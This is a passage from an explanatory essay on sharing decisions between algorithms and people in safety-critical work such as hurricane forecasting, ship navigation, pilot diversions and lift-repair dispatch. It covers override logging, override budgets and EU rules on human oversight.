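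In eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Dan Brown, the NHC's operations chief, explains that specialists decide which models best capture a storm and blend them, because individual models can "wildly flip" their forecasts from one run to the next. The specialists also examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out the storm's current structure, which Brown says an algorithm doesn't do.

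There is a stronger case for having a person read the aircraft data than for having a person blend the models. Dawes's evidence suggests that experts are good at finding and describing evidence but worse at combining it, and results from the 2026 season fit that. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September, DeepMind's model predicted storm strength about as accurately as the official forecasts, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). HCCA, an NHC tool that combines several models and corrects their biases, was more accurate than both. The season was not over, and a small difference in average error is weak evidence about accuracy in the worst storms. Even so, a specialist who wants to depart from the blend should probably be able to cite a reason from the aircraft data.

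Physics-based models also remain necessary. Most AI models still start from an estimate of the current atmosphere produced by a physics-based system, and forecasters who run both kinds can check one against the other because they don't share all the same weaknesses.

### Ships' officers and a second opinion

Ships' officers have less time than hurricane forecasters and usually less data. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, 66 seafarers and students gave mostly neutral answers to positive statements about trusting an AI assistant. Most disagreed that its advice had changed what they intended to do. Some doubted that it could handle a series of linked encounters rather than one at a time, and others worried that it would add to the alarms on the bridge. Participants also mentioned spoofing, in which someone transmits false GPS signals.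 Spoofing may be harder to notice than jamming because the display still shows a plausible position.

Officers' trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between a simple encounter and a crowded one. The assistant's advice was right both times, so the result is not evidence of misplaced trust, but the survey also can't show whether officers would notice bad advice.

For *Navigators’ views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2022) put 19 Swedish navigators, seven of them students, in ship simulators. In groups of three, they steered three ships through the same traffic, sometimes with a system that suggested changes of course or speed. The system assumed that every other ship would keep its course and speed.

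The navigators' favourite feature simulated a manoeuvre to show how the situation might develop. One described the ideal as "Let the computer do the mathematical work", with the navigator's seamanship deciding the rest. They all agreed that no algorithm could have seamanship, by which they meant an overview that includes how one's own actions affect other ships, which the system lacked. If two ships both use software that assumes the other will hold its course, both may turn, making the assumption false.

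How people respond to advice is stronger evidence than whether they think seamanship can be programmed. Navigators tended to dismiss the system when its advice conflicted with their judgement early in an exercise, and some called it dangerous. They were more tolerant of later conflicts if its first advice had matched their judgement. A few easy encounters could therefore lead navigators to trust a system in hard ones before it has proved reliable there. These findings come from interviews after exercises in calm weather and good visibility, and the study did not measure whether the advice made navigation safer.

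### Helping pilots before the emergency

*Beyond Recommendations* tested what happens when advice leaves out something important. The 32 pilots each flew three simulated emergencies with one of four versions of a tool for choosing a diversion airport. All four listed nearby airports with their weather and runways. The first had no AI. The second recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The third gave continuous support by highlighting possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, without recommending any. The fourth combined the highlights with recommendations.

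In the final scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommended Hanover but did not account for the other aircraft that would divert there. The researchers based the scenario on a real event in which Hanover had filled up.

| Version of the tool | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
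| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what was in the table, and had encouraged them to think further. Most of those who saw recommendations still did not think of the traffic. The two who did had ignored the recommendations and generated their own options. The tool also marked slightly wet runways in red, which put some pilots off Berlin although they knew that the runway was fine.

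The difference between having no AI and getting recommendations is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02), but the groups were too small to rank the three AI versions. The scenarios also came in a fixed order, and the recommendation in the first was good, so pilots had reason to trust the tool by the time it failed, just as people come to trust real systems after seeing them work.

Continuous support did not slow pilots down. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided about 85 to 119 seconds faster on average than those without AI. When a passenger had a heart attack, pilots with both continuous support and recommendations were about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, although the evidence for that difference is weak. Pilots with both had often picked an airport before anything went wrong, so they needed the recommendation only to confirm their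 plan, while pilots who first saw a recommendation during the emergency had to check it.

### People misjudge rare events too

People can also misjudge rare events. If a hazard occurs on one crossing in 500, about 55% of officers who have made 300 crossings will never have met it. Those officers may feel that it doesn't happen, while a colleague who met it last month may expect it too often. Zhang and colleagues note that societies prepare for the extremes of recent decades, so the damage tends to be especially large after a long quiet period or when an event far exceeds the old record. An AI model makes much the same mistake if its forecasts stay close to the worst event in its data.

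Specialists struggle as well. The 2025 Atlantic season had three Category 5 hurricanes. The NHC's official track forecasts that year were better than their 2020–2024 average, but its intensity forecasts were less accurate, according to a summary of its verification report by CIRA (2026), a research institute in Colorado. Aylward and colleagues cite accident data that attribute 56% of collisions at sea to violations of the collision regulations. Software that reminds officers of the rules might prevent some of these collisions, though an officer who knowingly breaks a rule could also ignore the reminder.

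Habit can also be mistaken for judgement. Four pilots who helped design the heart attack scenario said they would fly to Faro in Portugal or back to Tenerife rather than to Casablanca, which was closer. In the main study, 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, with or without AI, and some said that reluctance to divert to Africa was common among their colleagues but unwarranted.

A fair comparison treats both the person and the algorithm as imperfect judges of rare events. The person adds most when their evidence comes from a source the algorithm doesn't use. An officer can catch a false GPS position by looking out of the window, but not by checking a second screen fed by the same receiver.

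### Limits, defaults and vetoes

Organisations have three main ways to guard against advice that wrongly clears a hazardous operation. A *fixed safety limit* forbids an operation when a measurement, such as wind speed, passes a set value. A *cautious default* applies when the system's inputs are missing, contradictory or unlike its training data. A *human veto* lets someone stop an operation that the system has cleared.

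| Safeguard | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | A known danger that one measurement tracks well, with no time to deliberate | Misses new hazards and depends on the sensor |
| Cautious default | Faults and unfamiliar cases that software can detect, where waiting is safe | Frequent false alarms that staff learn to ignore |
| Human veto | Hazards that nobody listed, where someone has independent evidence and time to use it | Depends on attention, skill and willingness to speak up |

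A limit and a reviewer's veto can work together. Suppose a ferry company has the 1,000 cleared departures from the earlier example, and a wind limit stops 100 of them, of which 25 are unsafe. If a missed hazard counts as much as ten needless stops, the limit's 75 needless stops and 25 missed hazards give a weighted error total of 325, compared with 247.5 for the reviewer alone. If the reviewer then checks the other 900 departures and does as well as before, the combined total falls to about 219. But the remaining hazards may be harder to spot. If the reviewer catches only 20% of them, the total is about 319, hardly better than with the limit alone.

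A cautious default is most useful against bad inputs. If a ship's GPS position differs from the position its radar implies, the software can withdraw its advice and show the officer the reason, instead of calculating a precise course from a false position. The company has to choose the safe state in advance, which might be slowing down at sea or keeping a maintenance job closed on land. An aircraft running short of fuel has no safe state, so continuous support for the pilots' own planning may be more useful there than any default.

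Stopping is worthwhile once the chance of a hazard exceeds 9.1%, whereas going ahead requires at least 90.9% confidence that it is safe. It therefore makes sense to let one person stop an operation but to require a second opinion before anyone overrules a warning. The company must also accept that most vetoes will look mistaken afterwards. In the original example, 61% of the reviewer's stops were needless, but the stops still helped to halve the total cost. If a manager demands an explanation for each one, staff will learn to wait until they are fairly sure, when a ten-to-one cost ratio justifies stopping much earlier.

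## How to divide decisions between the algorithm and the person

Suppose a company maintains lifts in hospitals, offices and blocks of flats, and its repair desk receives 1,000 fault reports a month. For each report, an algorithm recommends either sending an engineer the same day or leaving the fault until the next scheduled visit, and a dispatcher decides. The numbers in this example are invented, but a real company could calculate its own from its records.

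Unlike a bail court or a welfare office, the lift company learns the outcome whichever option the dispatcher chose, because an engineer eventually visits every lift and can record whether the fault needed a same-day visit. Engineers should record this before they see what the algorithm recommended.

### Writing down the objective

The company starts by stating what the algorithm should minimise and who gains or loses. It chooses to minimise the hours people spend without a lift, and counts each hour five times in buildings where someone can't use the stairs. It also requires that no hospital goes overnight without a working lift. Those who gain or lose include tenants, the building owners who pay for the service, and the engineers who drive to late calls. A named manager approves the weights, so anyone who objects knows whom to ask.

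Managers can test the objective before anyone builds the software. They take 20 old reports, apply the written objective by hand and show the results to experienced dispatchers. If a dispatcher objects, the managers find out whether the objective lacks a fact, gives something the wrong weight or ignores a promise to a customer. When two customers compete for the last engineer of the day, the company also needs a rule agreed in advance, such as a fairness term or a right to trade places.

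### Auditing the dispatchers' noise

The exercise in which insurance underwriters priced the same customers was a *noise audit*. The lift company can run one in an afternoon. It picks 40 of last month's reports at random, because choosing only difficult ones would exaggerate the noise. Each of five dispatchers then decides separately on all 40, with the same information.

Suppose five dispatchers each decide whether to send an engineer for the same 40 reports. All five agree on 20 reports, split four to one on 12 and split three to two on 8. Five dispatchers make ten pairs, so 40 reports give 400 comparisons. A four-to-one split contains 4 disagreeing pairs and a three-to-two split contains 6, so there are 12 × 4 + 8 × 6 = 96 disagreements. On average, two dispatchers therefore disagree on 24% of reports. If one dispatcher sends an engineer for 12 of the 40 reports and another for 22, part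 of the noise is a difference in how cautious they are.

A month later, each of the five dispatchers gets ten of the reports again with the addresses changed. If they reverse 6 of these 50 decisions, or 12%, about half of the disagreement between colleagues is occasion noise, which means the same person judges the same case differently at different times. Agreeing on a common standard would not remove this noise. But with only 50 repeats, the true share of reversals could be from about 5% to 24%.

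The audit can't detect a mistake that all five dispatchers share. The company should also run the 40 reports through the algorithm several times, especially if a language model reads the callers' messages.

### Measuring the algorithm's errors by site

For the next two months, the algorithm runs while dispatchers decide without seeing its advice. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), a discussion paper from a forum of about 240 aviation professionals, suggests running a tool in parallel like this before staff rely on it. It also warns that a model that works at one airport may not work at another. An average month at the lift company's two depots looks like this.

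| Depot | Reports | Urgent faults | Urgent faults missed | Needless visits | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 700 | 210 | 14 (6.7%) | 21 | 35 (5%) |
| South | 300 | 90 | 27 (30%) | 18 | 45 (15%) |
| Both | 1,000 | 300 | 41 (13.7%) | 39 | 80 (8%) |

The algorithm's overall error rate is 8%, but it misses nearly a third of the urgent faults in the south. Many southern lifts have no sensors, so it has little data about them. Fitting sensors or having dispatchers ask callers a fixed set of questions would probably help more than telling dispatchers to be vigilant. The company should also check whether people report faults equally readily in both areas, since the algorithm's error figures don't include faults that nobody reported.

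### Logging overrides

Once dispatchers can see the recommendations, the company logs every decision, including those that follow the recommendation. Each entry holds the inputs, the software version, the recommendation, the final decision, any reason for an override and, later, the engineer's finding. Suppose dispatchers make 120 overrides in the first month. They made 15 of these to keep a promise to a customer, and the company reviews those separately because the engineer's finding can't show whether keeping the promise was right. The other 105 break down as follows.

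| Reason for override | Sent an engineer | Algorithm was wrong | Cancelled a visit | Algorithm was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact from the caller | 22 | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| An engineer had seen the lift | 8 | 6 | 12 | 10 |
| Hunch | 30 | 12 | 15 | 2 |

Override precision was 55% overall (58 of 105), just above the break-even point if both kinds of error are equally harmful. But it was 73% when dispatchers had a fact that someone else could check, and 31% when they had a hunch.

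If missing an urgent fault costs three times as much as a needless visit, it makes sense to let dispatchers send an engineer on a hunch, but not cancel a visit on one. Under that assumption, sending an engineer is worthwhile when the chance of an urgent fault is above 25%, while cancelling a visit requires more than 75% confidence that the fault can wait. Dispatchers' hunches were right 40% of the time when they sent an engineer and 13% of the time when they cancelled a visit.

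| Policy | Urgent faults missed | Needless visits | All errors | Cost (needless visit = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the algorithm | 41 | 39 | 80 | 162 |
| Allow every override | 28 | 41 | 69 | 125 |
| Allow only checkable reasons | 27 | 25 | 52 | 106 |
| Also allow hunches that send an engineer | 15 | 43 | 58 | 88 |

Banning all hunches gives the fewest errors, but banning only those that cancel a visit gives the lowest cost. The company would miss this if it recorded only how often each dispatcher was right. But one month is too short to be sure, because 12 correct hunches out of 30 are compatible with a true precision from 23% to 59%, and the lower end is below the 25% threshold.

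### Assigning each kind of report

The two months of parallel running also show how often dispatchers are wrong without advice, so the company can compare their error rate with the algorithm's for each kind of report.

| Kind of report | Reports a month | Algorithm's errors | Dispatchers' errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fault, working sensors | 600 | 15 | 48 | Algorithm |
| Lift without sensors | 250 | 50 | 30 | Dispatcher |
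| New model of lift | 100 | 13 | 12 | Both |
| Possible danger to people | 50 | 2 | 3 | Both |

The algorithm alone makes 80 errors and the dispatchers alone make 93. Giving each kind of report to whichever does better would reduce the total to 59, even if neither corrected the other's mistakes. For new models, the two have similar error rates but may make different mistakes, so a second opinion could help. When a report suggests possible danger, an engineer visits unless the dispatcher and the algorithm both agree to cancel.

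People still have a role after the algorithm takes over the 600 common faults. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, covers control rooms for railways, power grids and air traffic. It describes software that reschedules trains while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. The lift company could do the same, and still send 30 of the 600 reports to dispatchers each month to keep them in practice.

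Sharing a decision also takes time. Grid operators work out a *last time to decide* by subtracting the time an action takes from its deadline. If an engineer must reach a lift by 6 pm and the drive takes 40 minutes, the dispatcher has to decide by 5:20. A report that arrives at 5:15 leaves the dispatcher five minutes to think and call the building. The company needs a default in case the dispatcher hasn't decided by 5:20, and if there may be danger, the default should be to send an engineer.

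### Judging before seeing the advice

For the 100 reports about new models, the company asks dispatchers to record their own decision before they see the recommendation. Agudo's experiments suggest that this makes their first judgement more independent but may not stop them from adopting bad advice afterwards. The first decisions still give the company a continuing record of unaided judgement, which it can use to repeat the noise audit or to test whether dispatchers know things missing from the algorithm's inputs.

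The main drawback is time. At a minute each, first answers to all 1,000 reports would take nearly 17 hours a month, compared with 100 minutes for the new models alone.

Busy dispatchers may start entering any answer just to make the recommendation appear. If the log shows "leave until next visit" as the first answer to 98 of 100 reports, entered within three seconds and changed whenever the algorithm disagrees, dispatchers aren't judging the reports before they see the recommendation. Dispatchers can also become too attached to their first answers, in which case they will keep them about as often when the algorithm turns out to be right as when they were right themselves.

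### Entering context as data

A dispatcher can give the algorithm the missing fact and let it recalculate, instead of overruling it. The experiments with car-parts merchants support this approach, because merchants' changes raised overall profits only when they went into the forecast.

Suppose the algorithm puts the chance that a fault is urgent at 20%, and the caller then mentions a smell of burning. In past records, callers mentioned this smell for 30% of urgent faults and 5% of the others, so the smell multiplies the odds that the fault is urgent by six. The odds rise from 0.25 (20:80) to 1.5, a chance of 60%. The algorithm gives the smell the same weight for every customer, whereas a dispatcher acting alone might have ignored it or treated it as proof.

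The calculation assumes that the smell provides information the sensor readings don't. If a motor that smells of burning usually also shows a high temperature, the algorithm has already counted part of the evidence and 60% is too high. This would be visible in the log if only 40% of the reports rated at 60% turned out to be urgent. A new field has no history, so an expert has to guess its first weight.

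Staff may discover that ticking "burning smell" gets an engineer sent, and tick it whenever they want one. They then tick it more often, mostly on reports where it changes the recommendation, and engineers confirm the smell less often. If dispatchers keep writing the same fact, such as water in the lift shaft, under "other", the form needs a field for it.

### Allowing only listed reasons

A list of permitted reasons for overriding the algorithm lets people keep using their judgement where it has worked, and lets a supervisor check each override against the list. The list could include inconsistencies in the algorithm's output, which prompted the most useful overrides in the lending experiment.

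But dispatchers who lose the right to act on hunches may describe them differently. Suppose they relabel 30 of the 45 hunches as new facts from the caller. Overrides for that reason would rise from 40 to 70 a month, and their precision would fall from 70% to about 53%. If a supervisor sees overrides rise while precision falls, they can listen to some of the calls to check for relabelling.

Some dispatchers may instead stop correcting the algorithm, as Beck's experiment suggests. The log would then show fewer overrides but more uncorrected errors.

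No list can include a reason that nobody has thought of. The company could allow "other" as a reason if a second person agrees, but that person must be available at night. The company should not require any reason for sending an engineer to a possible danger.

### Giving people a budget of overrides

A company could also limit the number of overrides and let staff decide when to use them. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) work out how someone should use those limited overrides. In their model, a default rule gives one resource in each period to the needier of two households. When the other household would benefit more, a caseworker can use an override to give it the resource instead.

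The best strategy is to override when the gain is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. If V(τ, k) is the expected total benefit with τ periods and k overrides left, then:

threshold = V(τ − 1, k) − V(τ − 1, k − 1)

Suppose a dispatcher has one override for two shifts. In half of all shifts no override would help, and in the other half an override cuts the time without a lift by six hours. Keeping the override for the second shift is worth 0.5 × 6 = 3 hours on average, so the dispatcher should use it in the first shift if it would save at least three hours, which happens in 50% of first shifts.

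Now suppose that the useful overrides still save 6 hours on average, but 90% of them save 2 hours and 10% save 42. The threshold is still 3 hours, so the dispatcher should pass up the 2-hour gains and wait for a 42-hour gain, which occurs in only 5% of first shifts. Measuring the gains in euros instead of hours would multiply the gains and the threshold by the same amount, so the decision would stay the same.

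Pokharel and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of periods and overrides if the benefits to households come from a distribution that keeps its shape when shifted or stretched. How often to override depends on the shape of that distribution, not the size of the benefits. People should save their overrides when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and use them more steadily when most cases matter about equally.

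However, the model assumes that the caseworker knows the exact gain from each override and never makes a harmful one. Under those assumptions, a larger override budget can never make outcomes worse. The model therefore shows how to use overrides under a limit, but the reason for having a limit has to come from something else, such as scarce engineers, the risk of favouritism or a record of poor overrides.

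The paper compares the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers used their own judgement to place households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. They had no algorithm to override, so the researchers trained a small decision tree on 34 facts about each household to find the caseworkers' usual pattern, and counted every departure from it as discretion. Some of those departures may just be patterns the tree was too simple to capture.

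Caseworkers' choices varied with capacity. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that caseworkers would put a household in shelter against the tree's prediction were 19% lower. A comparable rise in exits from shelters raised those odds by 16%. The odds of any departure from the usual pattern were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and 41% lower in December than in October, when the US government's financial year begins.

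These results fit the idea that people ration discretion, but so do simpler explanations. Caseworkers may fill whatever beds are free, and households that have waited all weekend may have more unusual needs on Monday. Nobody set a formal limit on discretion in St. Louis, so we can't tell from the data whether a limit would have improved placements.

At the repair desk, a limit of 60 overrides a month would help only if dispatchers saved them for the right reports. If they used them as cases came up, they would run out around the middle of the month and reduce the algorithm's 80 errors to about 74. If they kept all 60 for checkable facts, they would reduce the errors to 52. A cluster of overrides early in the month, followed by none, suggests that dispatchers are not saving them. A rush of poor overrides in the last few days suggests that they are using up what is left. After the sixtieth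 override, the company could require a second person's agreement instead of forbidding any more. No limit should stop a dispatcher from sending an engineer to a dangerous lift.

### Passing uncertain cases to a person

The remaining option is to let the software choose which reports a person sees. In the simplest version, the algorithm handles the reports it can classify with high confidence and passes the rest to a person. The Flight Safety Foundation's paper similarly suggests that a tool should clearly mark low-confidence cases and refer them for human assessment.

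But a person may do no better than the algorithm on cases where its confidence is low. Suppose it has low confidence on 100 reports and would get 65% of them right. For 60 of these, someone in the building can describe the fault, and dispatchers would be right 80% of the time. For the other 40, nobody is there to ask, and dispatchers would be right 55% of the time. Passing all 100 to dispatchers gives 48 + 22 = 70 correct decisions. Passing them only the 60 and leaving the other 40 to the algorithm gives 48 + 26 = 74.

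*Learning to defer* means training the software to pass a case to a person when the person is more likely to be right than the software is. Developers use records of people's past decisions to estimate when a person is likely to be right. They can also require the person's chance of being right to be higher by a set margin, to allow for the cost of the person's time.

This depends on the algorithm's estimate of its own accuracy, which may be wrong for a new model of lift. If its recommendations are right only 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence, it is deciding cases that it should pass to a person. The company should calculate this accuracy separately for new lift models, because errors on them would hardly change the overall figure.

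The arrangement can also fail if dispatchers have too many deferred reports to handle. If the number rises from 100 to 250 a month with no extra staff, dispatchers have less time for each report, and their accuracy may fall below the estimate the software relies on. The log would then show shorter decision times and more errors on deferred reports. If most deferred reports come from the south, tenants there may also wait longer for a decision, so the company should compare waiting times between depots.

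### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets detailed duties of human oversight, but as of December 2026 they don't yet apply. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include some that manage workers, control access to essential services or keep transport infrastructure safe, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. According to the Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, stop the system safely and override it "in any particular situation".

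On a plain reading, that phrase is hard to reconcile with a closed list of reasons or a strict limit on overrides. But it doesn't obviously prevent a company from asking for a reason, or from letting a supervisor, rather than every dispatcher, make overrides.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

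The same regulation narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software meant only for convenience or efficiency does not gain a safety function just by being part of a regulated product, but a component also counts if its failure would endanger people or property. A tool that allocates gates to shorten passengers' walks would probably fall outside the definition. A tool that identifies dangerous lifts is a harder case, and the company should take legal advice on it.

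Organisations that use AI must already take measures to help their staff understand it. As an exception, they may also already process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The lift company might want to know whether disabled tenants wait longer for repairs, which could require data about their health. It may use such data only if that is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias.

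Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives individuals a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent, with safeguards that can include a right to human intervention. Only people hold the right, so a welfare claimant can use it but an airline that loses an airport gate can't.

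A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person signs off on everything the algorithm produces. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

In civil aviation, the AI Act works mainly through the sector's own rules, because the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it regulates AI safety components. EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a three-month consultation began in November 2025 and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. In September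 2026, EASA still presented the specifications as a proposal.

### What pilots and controllers ask for

In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) say AI should present pilots with options, never a fixed outcome. The software should also show how it selected the options and how confident it is in each. The associations want pilots to start any action themselves and to be able to override any automation that uses AI output. They consider "black box" systems, whose reasoning nobody can trace, unsuitable for safety uses.

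In the diversion experiment, recommendations led many pilots to overlook the traffic at Hanover. This gives some support to the demand for options, though highlighting information instead didn't fully solve the problem. The associations' broader claim that experienced pilots can rely on intuition in new situations is weaker, because such situations don't meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition.

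Controllers have similar demands. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) sets out the policy of their international federation, IFATCA, that AI should only support controllers' decisions and that controllers should bear less responsibility as automation increases and they become less able to intervene. IFATCA wants controllers involved from the earliest stages of design and given refresher training every year. It also says that controllers whose skills have faded for lack of training should handle less traffic when the system fails.

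The paper's most practical concern is who gets blamed when aircraft come too close together. Under IFATCA's policy, a controller isn't responsible if this happens because of a system's advice. But according to the paper, a controller who rejects optional advice will probably be held liable if aircraft then come too close.

Unequal blame could make people follow advice that they believe is wrong. Suppose a controller is 80% sure that the advice is wrong, and would face 10 units of blame for rejecting good advice but only 1 for following bad advice. The expected blame is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for rejecting the advice and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for following it. To minimise blame, the controller should follow the advice unless at least 91% sure that it is wrong. An employer that wants independent judgement therefore has to protect people whose reasonable overrides turn out badly.

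That protection must also cover the override log. ECA and IFALPA want to reconstruct exactly what a system showed its user, which requires detailed records. They also want the law to stop operational data being used against individuals in criminal or administrative proceedings, and professionals to give collective consent to its use. A dispatcher who expects a disciplinary hearing over a poor override may stop making good ones too, or record a safer reason than the true one. The lift company could use individual records to decide who needs training or who may override without a second opinion, and agree with staff in advance not to discipline them for honest mistakes.
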